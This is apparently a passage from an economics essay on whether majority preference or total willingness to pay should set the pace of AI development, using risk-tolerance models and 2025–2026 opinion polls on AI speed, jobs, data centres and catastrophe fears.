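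The five voters from earlier had favourite levels of 2, 3, 4, 6 and 9, so the majority chooses 4. With equal weights, the efficient pace is 4.8. If the voter at 2 has a cᵢ ten times as large as the others', the efficient pace falls to 3. If the voter at 9 has the larger cᵢ instead, it rises to 7.5. All three populations would give the pollster identical answers, and the majority would choose 4 in each, which is too fast when the efficient pace is 3 and too slow in the other two cases.

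If preferences are not quasi-linear, there may be a range of efficient levels. Kleinberg and Ma (2023), in *MRS Functions and the Pareto Interval in Public Good Provision*, find that the size and limits of this range depend on how much preferences differ and on the curvature of people's marginal valuations.

The quadratic form is also an assumption, and the result depends on it. Suppose instead that each unit of pace above or below a person's favourite costs them $100, however far away they already are. Going one unit faster then gains $100 for everyone who wants to go faster and costs everyone else $100, so it is worth doing exactly when a majority wants it. The efficient pace is therefore the median favourite, no matter how skewed the favourites are. Carson and Hanemann mention the statistical version of this, that the mean minimises the sum of squared errors and the median minimises the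 sum of absolute errors.

Many people who worry about AI would reject the symmetry in both versions. They may think that going too slowly delays some benefits, while going too fast could do irreparable damage. If each level above a person's favourite pace costs them $300 and each level below it costs them $100, another step up is worth taking only when more than three-quarters of people want it. Among the five voters, the step from 2 to 3 passes this test, since four gain $100 each and one loses $300. The step from 3 to 4 fails, since three gain $100 each and two lose $300 each. The efficient pace is therefore 3, one level slower than the majority's choice, even though the voters' favourite paces have a longer tail on the fast side.

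### The four cases

In a yes-or-no choice, whether the majority picks the efficient option depends on which side the majority is on and which way the extreme valuations pull the mean. The table gives an example of each combination, again with 100 people, of whom 28 are indifferent.

| Majority | Pull on the mean | Valuations of the faster pace | Median | Mean | Do the vote and the total conflict? |
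|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caution | Towards speed | 64 lose $1,000, 8 gain $12,000 | −$1,000 | +$320 | Yes |
| Caution | Towards caution | 8 lose $12,000, 56 lose $1,000, 8 gain $1,000 | −$1,000 | −$1,440 | No |
| Speed | Towards speed | 8 gain $12,000, 56 gain $1,000, 8 lose $1,000 | +$1,000 | +$1,440 | No |
| Speed | Towards caution | 64 gain $1,000, 8 lose $12,000 | +$1,000 | −$320 | Yes |

The majority's pace and the efficient pace can differ only if the skew pulls the mean away from the majority's side and past zero. If the eight supporters in the top row gained $5,000 each, the mean would be −$240, and the slower pace would still be the efficient one.

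When there are many paces to choose from, the two standards usually pick different ones in all four cases, but they sometimes agree on whether to speed up or slow down. A cautious majority whose most worried members have very large stakes may vote for a modest slowdown when the efficient choice is a drastic one. An enthusiastic majority may likewise vote for a slightly faster pace when a much faster one would maximize total willingness to pay.

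Judging the pull by the longest tail can give the wrong answer. von Hippel (2005) shows that the textbook rule, that the mean lies on the same side of the median as the longer tail, often fails when many people share the same value. In a US survey of the number of adults per household, the long tail was on the right, but the mean was to the left of the median. The rule also fails in the 100-person example if one citizen loses $40,000. The longest tail then runs towards caution, but the mean, at −$70, is still well above the median of −$1,000, because the eight large gains together raise the mean more than the single larger loss lowers it. The safe method is to add up the valuations on each side.

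Polls show that the United States has a cautious majority, but they don't show which of the two cases with a cautious majority applies. In an Economist/YouGov survey from May 2026, 71% of Americans thought AI was moving too fast, according to Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026).

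## From tolerance of catastrophe to willingness to pay

Many of the people who would pay the most to influence the pace of AI development probably fear a catastrophe, and they usually express that fear as a probability. Converting that probability into willingness to pay takes a few assumptions about how people value their lives and incomes.

### The highest risk worth taking

A person's risk tolerance is the highest probability of catastrophe they would accept in exchange for a stated benefit from AI. *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones 2023) provides a scale for measuring it. A typical US figure for the value of a 40-year-old's life is $10 million. Spread over 40 remaining years, that is $250,000 a year, or about six times the average person's yearly consumption of $40,000. We can therefore set the utility of living at today's consumption to 6 and the utility of death to 0, in units where a 1% rise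 in consumption adds about 0.01.

We also need to know how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people get richer, which economists measure by relative risk aversion. If consumption doubles, an extra dollar becomes worth half as much when relative risk aversion is 1, a quarter as much when it is 2 and an eighth as much when it is 3. If c is consumption as a multiple of today's level, utility is 6 + log c in the first case, 7 − 1/c in the second and 6.5 − 1/(2c²) in the third.

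Suppose AI would either kill a person or make them ten times richer. They should accept a risk p of death as long as (1 − p) times their new utility is at least 6.

| Relative risk aversion | Utility at ten times today's consumption | Highest acceptable risk of death | Highest acceptable risk for unlimited wealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (log utility) | 8.30 | 28% | Anything short of certain death |
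| 2 | 6.90 | 13% | 14% |
| 3 | 6.50 | 8% | 8% |

When relative risk aversion is above 1, utility has a ceiling. If risk aversion is 2, the ceiling is 7. A person with ten times today's consumption is already close to that ceiling, so even unlimited wealth would justify hardly any more risk than a tenfold increase in consumption would.

Jones also calculates how long people would want rapid development to continue. Suppose AI raises consumption by 10% a year but brings a 1% risk of extinction each year. With log utility, it is best to continue for 40 years, when consumption has risen 55-fold and the accumulated risk of extinction is one in three. With relative risk aversion of 2, it is best to stop after four and a half years, when consumption is up by 57% and the accumulated risk is 4%. People who agree on every fact about AI can therefore want very different paces of development. If the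 annual risk is 2%, however, it is best to stop immediately in both cases.

In a second model, the alternative to AI is ordinary growth of 2% a year, and the extinction risk comes all at once. The highest acceptable risk is 35% when relative risk aversion is just above 1, 4.9% when it is 2 and 1.9% when it is 3. The last two figures are lower than those in the table partly because people would also get richer without AI.

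*The Economics of p(doom)*, by Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner, finds a much lower tolerance. In its main case, a benevolent planner can raise growth from 1.75% to 30% a year, discounts the future at 3% a year and has relative risk aversion of 1.5. This planner would accept an immediate extinction risk of at most 0.28%. With log utility, the limit would be 45%.

The 0.28% figure depends heavily on the value assigned to life. Growiec and Prettner set utility to zero at bare subsistence, and their results match a starting consumption of about 47,000 times that level. With relative risk aversion of 1.5, this makes a year of life worth more than 400 times a year's consumption, compared with six times for Jones. With Jones's value and everything else unchanged, the planner would accept a risk of about 16%. Growiec and Prettner also doubt that typical preferences will decide the matter, because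 they expect a few political leaders and heads of AI companies to make the choice and suspect that these people are unusually willing to take existential risks.

The public's stated expectations are far stricter than any of these figures. The University of Queensland's *New research reveals a huge AI safety expectation gap* (2026) reports that 94% of 933 Australians expect AI to be at least as safe as commercial aviation, where the risk of death is about one in 30 million per flight. But someone could hold that expectation and still accept a higher risk in exchange for a tenfold rise in income.

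### Age and health

AI might also lengthen people's lives, and the ceiling on the value of consumption does not limit this benefit. In Jones's second model, if AI also halves the ordinary death rate, the acceptable extinction risk rises from 4.9% to 29% for someone with relative risk aversion of 2.

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) takes this reasoning much further. It assumes that people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence, and that rejuvenation medicine could extend this to 1,400 years. If the only alternative is never to build superintelligence, launching it immediately raises life expectancy as long as the risk of killing everyone is below about 97%. That is the break-even point for average years of life, but most people would refuse at a much lower risk. Bostrom concedes that few would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining life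 or ended it at once. The calculation also counts only people already alive, so it leaves out everyone whose birth an extinction would prevent.

Age matters more when the gain is smaller. If superintelligence adds 20 years to everyone's life, the same formula gives a break-even risk of 67% for someone with 10 years left and 25% for someone with 60 years left. Bostrom concludes that, other things equal, old, sick or poor people should prefer an earlier launch than young and comfortable people. People's reported preferences may not follow this pattern, because an old person may worry about a grandchild, and groups may disagree about how dangerous AI is.

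When safety research can reduce the risk over time, the choice is how long to wait. Waiting makes the launch safer, but some people die in the meantime. In Bostrom's simplest timing model, the best delay is usually less than ten years, though it is longer if the initial risk is very high and safety research is slow. Many of the later versions favour reaching the necessary capability quickly and then pausing briefly before full deployment. Such a plan is hard to place on a single scale from slow to fast.

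Illness can make a person willing to pay for faster AI rather than to prevent it, even if their beliefs and tastes stay the same. For example, a patient with relative risk aversion of 2 might have a 50% chance of dying from a disease, which faster AI would reduce to 20% while adding a 10% risk of catastrophe. The patient's chance of survival would rise from 50% to 72%, and they would give up about 65% of their consumption for the faster pace, whereas a healthy person with the same beliefs and tastes would pay to prevent it.

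### Paying to avoid a risk or being paid to take one

If a healthy person sees no benefit in a faster pace and believes it would add a 10% risk of death, the faster pace would lower their expected utility from 6 to 5.4. Their WTP to prevent the change is the cut in consumption that would also lower their expected utility to 5.4. Their WTA is the rise in consumption that would return it to 6 despite the risk. Both changes in consumption are permanent, so each figure is a share of consumption every year.

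For a risk p, the formulas are:

- With log utility, WTP is 1 − e^(−6p) and WTA is e^(6p/(1−p)) − 1.
- With relative risk aversion of 2, WTP is 6p/(1 + 6p) and WTA is 6p/(1 − 7p).

| Added risk of death | WTP, log utility | WTA, log utility | WTP, risk aversion 2 | WTA, risk aversion 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5.8% | 6.2% | 5.7% | 6.5% |
| 5% | 26% | 37% | 23% | 46% |
| 10% | 45% | 95% | 38% | 200% |
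| 14% | 57% | 166% | 46% | 4,200% |
| 20% | 70% | 348% | 55% | No amount is enough |

For a 1% risk, the amount a person would pay to avoid it is about the same as the amount they would want in return for accepting it. For a 10% risk, a person with log utility who consumes $40,000 a year would pay $18,000 a year to avoid it but want $38,000 a year to accept it. With relative risk aversion of 2, the figures are $15,000 and $80,000.

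Higher risk aversion lowers WTP and raises WTA, because each dollar given up hurts more than the last and each dollar received helps less. For someone with relative risk aversion of 2, the compensation needed becomes infinite at a risk of one in seven (about 14%).

A separate calculation supports the figures for small risks. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) multiplies a 1% risk by a $10 million value of life to get a WTP of $100,000, more than a year's GDP per person. The table gives about $2,300 a year for a 1% risk, or just over $90,000 across 40 years. The same multiplication for a 10% risk would give $1 million, but the table gives only $600,000 to $720,000, because people run short of money.

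Behavior in a real emergency may be a better guide than these formulas. Jones notes that the United States in effect gave up about 4% of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic, in response to a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. By the $10 million standard, eliminating that risk would have been worth $30,000 per person, or about 35% of a year's GDP per person. The comparison is loose, since the 4% didn't eliminate the risk, and Jones sees little sign that it was the right amount to spend.

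For a 10% extinction risk, Growiec and Prettner's central case with log utility gives a WTP of 87.5% of consumption every year, about twice the 45% in the table. Their representative person gives up consumption in a world that safe AI makes 30% richer each year, so extinction would destroy a much better future. With Jones's value of life, the WTP would still be about 80%.

These calculations treat extinction like any other cause of death. Jones acknowledges that many people think a 10% chance of human extinction is worse than the death of 10% of the population, although the risk to each individual is the same. *The Paradox of Doom* (2025) identifies an opposing effect. Having children offers some protection against one's own death but none against extinction, so people who come to expect extinction may become more impatient and thus less willing to invest in preventing it. Their WTP may therefore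 rise by less than their fear would suggest.

### Who holds the right to choose the pace

*Contingent Valuation*, an article on surveys of environmental goods, explains that the choice between willingness to pay (WTP) and willingness to accept (WTA) depends on who has the property right. For AI, WTP is the appropriate measure if developers have a right to proceed, and WTA if the public has a right to a safe pace.

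Under the developers' right, people's incomes limit how much they would pay to avoid a risk they fear. With relative risk aversion of 2 and $40,000 of consumption, someone who expects an added risk of 10% would pay $15,000 a year to avoid it. Someone who expects 50%, five times the risk, would pay $30,000, only twice as much.

There is no such limit under the public's right. Suppose the valuations in the earlier 100-person example are yearly amounts, and one of the 64 opponents now believes that the faster pace would add a 15% risk of death. If this person has relative risk aversion of 2 and $40,000 of consumption, their WTP is about $19,000. The total measured by WTP then falls from +$32,000 to about +$14,000, so the faster pace is still efficient. But no payment is enough if valuations are measured by WTA, so this person has a veto of the kind described earlier, and the mean has no finite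 value however large the population.

The choice of measure matters much less for the 63 milder opponents. The original total would become negative only if the average WTA of the 64 exceeded $1,500. But under the formulas, someone with relative risk aversion of 2 who would pay $1,000 out of $40,000 to avoid a risk has a WTA of only about $1,060. Who holds the right therefore affects the result mainly through the few people who see the largest dangers.

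A right to the fastest pace would cause the same problem in reverse. The patient described earlier would lose so much from a slowdown that no payment could compensate them. If the frightened citizen and the patient each had a right to their preferred pace, either speeding up or slowing down would override someone's right.

The difficulty shrinks when the proposed change is small. Suppose the present pace already carries a 10% risk of catastrophe and a faster one would raise it to 12%. Someone with relative risk aversion of 2 would give up about 12% of consumption to prevent the increase and accept about 16% as compensation for it. These figures are fairly close. But each further increase in risk requires more compensation, and the amount needed grows without limit as the total risk approaches 23%. Some people may also refuse any payment on principle, however small the increase.

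### When the enthusiasts are richer

Income affects the mean as well as the limits. Three people who have relative risk aversion of 2 and fear the same 10% risk, but consume $20,000, $40,000 and $80,000 a year, would pay about $4,000, $15,000 and $45,000 a year to avoid it. The richest person adds more than 11 times as much to total willingness to pay as the poorest, though the richest person's expected loss of wellbeing is only 1.3 times as large.

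It is uncertain whether this effect favours faster or slower AI development. Jones points out that poorer people should be more willing to gamble on much higher living standards. With relative risk aversion of 2, the person who consumes $20,000 would accept a 26% risk of death for a tenfold rise in consumption, while the person who consumes $80,000 would accept only 6%. If this were the only consideration, counting in dollars would shift the mean towards caution.

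But rich people may also have more to gain from AI, for example because they own shares in the companies. If the eight supporters in the 100-person example consume twice as much as everyone else, a dollar is worth a quarter as much to them when relative risk aversion is 2. Each supporter's $12,000 gain then adds about as much wellbeing as $3,000 would for an opponent. The faster pace still has a net value of $32,000 in money, but its net effect on wellbeing is equivalent to a loss of about $40,000 for people with ordinary incomes.

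### Median or mean in environmental surveys

Environmental economists have argued for decades about how to summarise valuations with a long tail. In one common survey format, each respondent sees a single price and says yes or no. *Welfare Evaluations in Contingent Valuation Experiments with Discrete Responses* (Hanemann, 1984) introduced two ways to turn these answers into a money value, one based on the mean and the other on the median. Hanemann and Kanninen note in *The Statistical Analysis of Discrete-Response CV Data* that the median is easier to estimate without assuming a particular distribution. The median is the price at which half the respondents would say yes, whereas the mean depends on guesses about the highest valuations, as in the chatbot survey.

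The choice between the median and the mean mattered after the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled oil off Alaska in 1989. The state commissioned a survey on what US households would pay for a plan to prevent another such spill. The researchers, who included Carson and Hanemann, multiplied the median of about $31 per household by the number of households to get a total of $2.8 billion. They considered this total conservative because the mean was higher, though the mean depended heavily on the curve they fitted.

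The survey was also conservative in asking about WTP. If the public had a right to an unspoiled coast, the proper question was how much compensation people would require. In 1993 a panel of leading economists, convened by the US government to assess such surveys, recommended asking about WTP because it was the conservative choice.

These choices made sense in a lawsuit, where the aim was a defensible minimum. They would be less suitable for finding the efficient pace of AI, because the median follows the majority and would hide any conflict between the vote and the total. A more informative study would report mean WTP and the share of people on each side who would refuse any compensation.

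## What surveys show about strength of feeling on AI's pace

The 64% and 8% in the 100-person example come from one poll. Other pollsters have found similar-sized majorities for a slower pace, and even fewer people who want a faster one. They have learned much less about how strongly each group feels.

### How many people want a different pace

The Associated Press-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research (AP-NORC) surveyed 2,140 US adults from 24 to 28 September 2026 and asked about the speed of AI development in the United States. Labow reports that 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans thought development was too fast. Associated Press' *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports that 27% of adults thought the speed was about right.

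In February, 63% of US adults thought AI was advancing too quickly and 2% too slowly, according to Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026). YouGov polled Americans for The Economist twice in the spring and found that 71% and then 65% thought it was advancing too fast. Blue Rose Research, a firm that also tests which videos raise support for Democrats, reported a similar result in its slides *AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis* (2026).

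The last column of the table gives the break-even ratio, the number of opponents of a faster pace for each supporter.

| Poll | Date in 2026 | Too fast | About right | Too slow | Break-even ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP-NORC, from Labow | September | 64% | 27% | 8% | 8 |
| YouGov | 29 May–1 June | 65% | 22% | 1% | 65 |
| YouGov | 9–11 May | 71% | – | 2% | 36 |
| Pew Research Center | February | 63% | 19% | 2% | 32 |
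| Blue Rose Research | Early 2026 | 57% | 26% | 2% | 29 |

The ratio varies so much because the minority is tiny. If Pew's 2% is rounded from anything between 1.5% and 2.5%, the ratio could be from 25 to 42. Sampling error in AP-NORC's 8% gives a ratio of about 7 to 10, so chance doesn't explain the difference between the two polls.

A more likely explanation is that the surveys treated people with no firm view differently. In Pew's survey, 16% were not sure, whereas AP-NORC's three answers add up to 99%. If Pew's unsure respondents had split evenly among the other answers, "too slowly" would have risen from 2% to about 7%. In that case, most of the eight supporters in the 100-person example would have only weak preferences. The two committed supporters would need to gain about $48,000 each, instead of $12,000, to keep the total gains at $96,000.

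A slightly faster pace would hardly affect the people who answered "about right", so the 100-person example treats them as indifferent. But a much faster pace would presumably make them worse off, and the ratio in the AP-NORC poll would rise from 8 to about 11. They would also lose from a large slowdown. If 64 people gained from it and the other 35 lost, it would be inefficient if the losers cared more than about 1.8 times as much as the winners. The polls are therefore much stronger evidence against speeding up than for a large slowdown.

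Opinion seems to have hardened over time. In a 2023 Sentience Institute survey, 49% thought AI development was too fast and 2.5% thought it was too slow (*AI policy insights from the AIMS survey*). There are fewer polls on pace outside the United States. Almost two-thirds of Australians think AI is moving too fast, according to Safe AI Campaign's *Australian attitudes towards AI regulation* (2026), although the group campaigns for regulation.

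Some well-known polls don't measure whether people want AI to develop faster or slower. For Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), pollsters telephoned 1,397 US adults in March and asked whether AI was developing faster than they had expected. Just over half said it was, but people can be surprised by the pace and still be pleased with it. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that 39% think AI does more harm than good and 9% think it does more good than harm. The other 52% see equal amounts of each, which is compatible with almost any view on pace.

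### What "too fast" leaves out

Someone tired of new features on their phone and someone who expects human extinction can both say that AI is moving too fast. Neither has to give anything up or specify how much slower it should go.

Most US voters don't seem to want a full stop to AI development. The AI Policy Institute is an advocacy group, and its *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026) describes a survey in which 1,007 likely US voters chose between pairs of policies for the most advanced AI. They preferred mandatory standards to no regulation by 78% to 8%, mandatory standards to a ban on more powerful AI by 66% to 21%, and a ban to no regulation by 63% to 17%. Standards beat both alternatives, so the survey found too few all-or-nothing voters to create a circular majority. If standards mean a moderate pace, this is the kind of outcome the median voter theorem predicts.

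People may also answer with others in mind. In YouGov's late-May survey, 37% of Americans expected AI to affect them personally for the better and 35% for the worse, while 17% expected mostly good effects on the economy and 41% mostly bad ones. Since 65% thought AI was advancing too quickly, at least 30% held that view without expecting AI to harm them personally.

This complicates the use of polls in a cost-benefit calculation. If valuations included only people's own gains and losses, the two sides would be about equal in number, and the break-even ratio would be close to 1. But people can also be willing to pay to protect others, just as they would pay to protect an Alaskan coast they will never visit. With those concerns included, a large majority is still on the cautious side.

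### Strong answers and low priorities

Polls that offer a "very" or "strongly" option give some idea of how intense people's feelings are. Quinnipiac found that 38% of Americans were very concerned about AI and 6% were very excited. Among people who thought they knew a great deal about AI, the figures were 50% and 12%.

The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026) reports another survey, which asked 1,330 adults about AI's effect on the United States over the next ten years. 22% answered "very negative" and 20% "somewhat negative", compared with 7% "very positive" and 11% "somewhat positive". If a "somewhat" counts as one point and a "very" as two, the pessimists average 1.5 points and the optimists 1.4. There are 2.3 pessimists for every optimist, so the optimists would need to feel 2.3 times as strongly to balance them, but on this scale they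 feel slightly less strongly.

However, the scale can't detect a long tail, because a person who would pay $100 for a change gets the same two points as one who would pay $100,000. Since nobody can score more than two points, the optimists could never average 2.3 times as much as the pessimists, however strongly they felt.

Rankings of political issues suggest that most people's concern is mild. In *The public wants a say in AI development*, Gold (2026) reports on a September poll of 1,502 registered voters. Half thought AI was moving too fast, but AI ranked last among 13 issues they cared about. The poll was for a new group launched by Alex Bores, a New York politician whom the AI industry had opposed. In Blue Rose's ranking from early 2026, AI was 29th of 39 issues, although it had risen more than any other over the previous year.

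The low priority voters give AI makes it easier for a small minority to outweigh the majority in total willingness to pay. If the typical opponent would pay only $50 to avoid a faster pace, the 8% who favor it would need to gain an average of just over $400 each for it to be efficient. But issue rankings reflect the typical voter, and total willingness to pay may depend on the few who put AI first.

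Voters may also rank an issue low because they expect little from politicians. According to Labow, 39% of adults trust neither party to do a good job on AI. Ron Theusch, a truck driver from Minnesota who expects self-driving trucks to take over his route, told the Associated Press that he had no way to control what happened. Someone in his position could be willing to pay a lot for slower AI development without ranking AI high as an election issue. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) argues that campaigns about jobs, relationships and mental health could turn such worries into political pressure.

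### Opposition to local data centres

The strongest feelings in recent surveys concern data centres. According to Gallup's *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area*, 71% of Americans opposed one in their area in March 2026, compared with 53% who opposed a local nuclear plant. Some 48% strongly opposed a data centre and 7% strongly favoured one, so about two-thirds of opponents felt strongly but only about a quarter of supporters did. In another poll, reported in TechRadar's *69% of Americans oppose local AI data centers in 2026 poll* (2026), strong support was lower, at 4%.

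These figures do not measure feeling about AI's pace, because opponents often gave other reasons. Half of the opponents Gallup surveyed mentioned the resources that data centres use, such as water and energy, and about a fifth mentioned traffic, crowding or other effects on local life. When Quinnipiac offered opponents a list of possible reasons, 72% chose electricity costs.

*Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (Annenberg Public Policy Center, 2026) reports that strong opposition to local data centres rose from 31% in the spring to 44% in the summer, while views of AI as a whole hardly changed. Frequent AI users were much less likely than non-users to expect AI to harm the country (29% against 54%), but almost as likely to oppose a data centre nearby (60% against 64%). Local opposition could slow AI development if it stops enough data centres, but many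 opponents would be trying to avoid higher electricity bills.

### Studies that force a trade-off

Trade-off questions are more revealing because people have to give up one thing to get another. Noetel (2026), in *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think*, describes several from the survey of 933 Australians that also asked about aviation safety. Eighty per cent would support delaying advanced AI by ten years to reduce the risk of a catastrophe from 5% to 0.5%, and a majority would support a delay of 50 years.

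These answers measure willingness to pay in years of waiting. The median Australian would wait at least 50 years for a reduction of 4.5 percentage points. Many adults can't expect to live another 50 years, so many respondents were in effect agreeing to give up every benefit that advanced AI might bring them. It isn't clear how large a sacrifice they considered this, since people who expect little good from AI lose little by waiting.

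Noetel also reports that half the respondents would refuse even a 1% risk of catastrophe in return for solving climate change and adding 20 years to people's lives. The median risk tolerance for that benefit is therefore about 1%. By the life-expectancy arithmetic in Bostrom's paper, someone with 40 years left would break even at a risk of 33%. Respondents may have accepted less risk because they were thinking of their children or didn't believe in the promised benefits. Some may object to gambling with everyone's lives at any odds. The size of this last group matters a great deal when estimating a mean, because no payment would satisfy them.

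The largest study covers seven countries. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States in December 2025. They used a conjoint experiment, in which people choose between packages whose features vary at random. Each respondent compared nine pairs of proposals for regulating AI, three each on the workplace, policing and warfare. Each proposal had three features:

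- Its purpose was to strengthen either "people's safety against AI harms" or "technological innovation in AI".
- Its authors were either governments or technology firms.
- It applied either nationally or internationally.

People chose proposals for safety roughly 56% of the time and proposals for innovation roughly 44% of the time, a gap of 12 percentage points. This was about four times the gap for either of the other features. The 12-point gap understates the preference for safety, because in about 43% of the pairs both proposals had the same purpose, so purpose could not affect the choice. In the remaining pairs, people must have chosen the safety proposal about 60% of the time.

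The experiment gives some information about how strongly people feel, since it shows that they care more about the purpose of AI regulation than about who writes the rules. But none of the features was a price, so the 12 points can't be converted into money. Lundgren and Tallberg asked about the purpose of regulation, and a person could choose safety while being content with the present pace of AI development.

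The preference for safety was strongest in the United Kingdom, Germany and the United States and weaker in India. In China it was too weak to be statistically significant. Because India and China have such large populations, global opinion may be less lopsided than American opinion. Lundgren and Tallberg also found a weaker preference for safety among elites, whom they define as people with high education, high income and a managerial or professional job. Elites count for more in total willingness to pay than in a vote.

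### The case that the largest stakes favour speed

The people with the most to gain from faster AI include company founders, investors and patients waiting for a cure. There are few founders and large investors, but their gains could be enormous. If each of the 64% of roughly 270 million US adults would pay $100 to avoid a slightly faster pace, their losses would total about $17 billion. If the same change raised the value of AI companies worth $5 trillion by 1%, their shareholders would gain $50 billion.

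Part of that $50 billion might come at the expense of workers and rival firms, whose losses should also be counted, and some of the shareholders live abroad. But ownership is concentrated enough to create a long tail of people with large stakes, since only 28% of Americans told Blue Rose that they owned stocks or bonds. The industry's campaign spending also suggests strong feelings. *A New York House primary has become an AI industry family feud* (Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi, 2026) describes one contest that drew millions of dollars.

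Quinnipiac's results by income are consistent with this. Among households with less than $50,000 a year, 4% were very excited about AI and 40% were very concerned, a ratio of one to ten. Among those with more than $200,000, the figures were 16% and 31%, or about one to two. Weighting people by income would narrow the gap between the two sides but not close it.

The evidence on patients is mostly indirect. Medical research was the only one of 13 areas in Annenberg's summer survey where more people expected AI to do good (57%) than harm (16%). Coinlive reports that Anthropic surveyed 51,993 Americans in late 2025, and that 48% put curing cancer or Alzheimer's disease among their top three uses for AI. But only 2% to 8% of people say AI is moving too slowly, so most people who hope for cures evidently don't want it to go faster. They may want more medical research with the AI that already exists.

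If illness made people want faster AI development, older people should want it more than younger people do, but the polls are mixed. In YouGov's survey, adults aged 45 and over were less likely than younger adults to think the pace was about right (18% against 28%). AP-NORC found that people under 30 were more worried than those over 60. None of these polls reports results separately for seriously ill people, so the views of the patients with most at stake are unknown.

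### The case that the largest stakes favour caution

People who expect to lose their jobs have a reason to want a slower pace. Gallup found that 79% of Americans expect AI to reduce the number of US jobs over the next ten years. But in Quinnipiac's survey, only 10% of employed people were very concerned that AI would make their own job obsolete, and 48% were not concerned at all. That 10% is about 6% of all adults, the same as the share who are very excited about AI. Losing a career can easily cost more than a year's pay, while being excited about AI doesn't imply a gain of that size.

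Other surveys found more worry about jobs, but the numbers are unreliable. In Blue Rose's March survey, 56% were concerned that they or a relative would lose a job in the next year because of AI, while 52% were concerned that they or a relative would lose a job in that time for any reason. Anyone with the first concern should also have the second, so the first figure should not be higher. Some respondents were probably expressing a general dislike of AI.

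Fear of catastrophe could create a much longer tail in the distribution of willingness to pay. In YouGov's survey, 22% of Americans agreed with the researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's claim that everyone on Earth will die if anybody builds superintelligence, while 50% disagreed. A quarter of Australians see a risk of human extinction from AI within 20 years, according to Roy Morgan's *Growing majority of Australians believe AI creates more problems than it solves* (2025). The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, found that two-thirds of US adults think such AI is likely to cause "significant harm to humanity" without proper safeguards.

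The usual American value of a life is $10 million, so even a small change in this risk is worth a lot. Suppose 22 of the 100 people in the earlier example believe that a faster pace would raise their chance of dying by a tenth of a percentage point. Avoiding that increase would be worth $10,000 to each of them, or $220,000 in total, more than twice what the eight supporters gain. Jones uses the same value in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?* to argue that spending 5% of GDP a year on reducing the danger could be justified.

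The same arithmetic can support a faster pace. About one US adult in a hundred dies each year. If faster development would give that one person a 10% chance of being saved by a new treatment, the gain would be worth $1 million at $10 million per life. Most people who die are old, so counting years of life instead would give a smaller figure, but it could still exceed the $220,000. The direction of the skew therefore depends heavily on whether people expect faster AI to prevent more deaths than it causes.

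People also probably would not pay as much as these calculations imply. If 22% of Americans fully believed that superintelligence would kill everyone and expected it soon, AI should not have come last in a list of 13 issues. Those who agreed may think it is decades away or impossible to stop, or they may have agreed with a dramatic statement without much thought.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports surveys of 89 people who attended a Harvard event about the book in which Yudkowsky makes this argument. Their median estimate of the chance that unimpeded AI development would cause extinction or severe disempowerment rose from 50% before the event to 70% after it. Because these people chose to attend, the surveys show that a very worried group exists but not how large it is. Among those who knew little about the subject, 60% raised their estimate and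 nobody lowered it, while among self-described experts 20% lowered it and nobody raised it. Estimates that can change this much in one evening are a shaky basis for a calculation that depends on the most worried few.

The surveys suggest that feelings are stronger on the side of caution, at least among ordinary people. More people give strong answers in favour of caution than in favour of speed, and most people in Australia would accept a very long delay. The case for speed depends mainly on large financial and medical gains to a few people. These surveys were not designed to measure those gains, which could still be large enough to make a faster pace efficient.

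### A study that could settle the direction

No survey seems to have asked people what they would pay to change the pace of AI. One could describe two concrete paces, such as two in which each new generation of frontier models arrives a year apart. Respondents would pick one and then say whether they would still want it if it added a randomly chosen amount to their yearly taxes. The Michigan survey on school spending used a simpler version of this question. Another group would instead say whether they would accept the pace they liked less in return for a payment, which would measure willingness to accept (WTA).

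At Pew's 2%, an ordinary survey of 2,000 people would include only about 40 who want faster AI development, which is too few. Researchers could ask 50,000 people a short screening question, roughly as many as Anthropic surveyed, and then interview the 1,000 or so who wanted a faster pace and a similar number from each of the other groups. They would also need to seek out seriously ill people, large shareholders, workers in threatened occupations and people who expect a catastrophe. To estimate the national mean, they would then weight each group by its share of the population.

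The survey should ask some respondents about a change of one year and others about a change of five. If both groups were willing to pay the same amount, their answers would probably reflect a general attitude to AI, as with Blue Rose's question about jobs. The survey should also ask how likely respondents think a catastrophe or a cure is at each pace. This would show how much of the disagreement comes from different beliefs, which new evidence might change.

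A survey would still miss most of the few people with the most money at stake, but share prices could help supply the missing information. When a government unexpectedly announces a measure that would speed up or slow down AI, the change in the value of AI companies is an estimate of what their owners expect to gain or lose. Economists would have to remove the effects of other news that day and find another method for companies without traded shares.

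If the mean valuation of a faster pace, including the owners' gains, were negative by WTP, the cautious majority's choice would also be efficient. Using WTA for the opponents' losses would strengthen that result. If the mean were positive by WTP but negative by WTA, the efficient choice would depend on who has the right to choose the pace, which surveys can't determine.

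## Whether strength of preference should count in a democratic decision

Suppose a survey of that kind showed that the 100-person example was accurate. The faster pace would be worth $32,000 in total, and 64 people would still vote against it, with 8 in favour. Whether a democracy should then follow the total depends on an argument about values:

1. Policy should do the most good overall.
2. How strongly people want or oppose a policy shows how much good or harm it would do them.
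3. So a minority with strong preferences can rightly outweigh a majority with mild ones.

The British philosopher Michael Dummett defended something like the first premise in 1984. He thought it more reasonable to maximize people's total satisfaction than the number of people satisfied. On this view, majority rule is only a rough way to find the option with the greatest total satisfaction, and it works badly when one side cares much more than the other. The second premise is easier to dispute.

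### Strong feelings and large stakes

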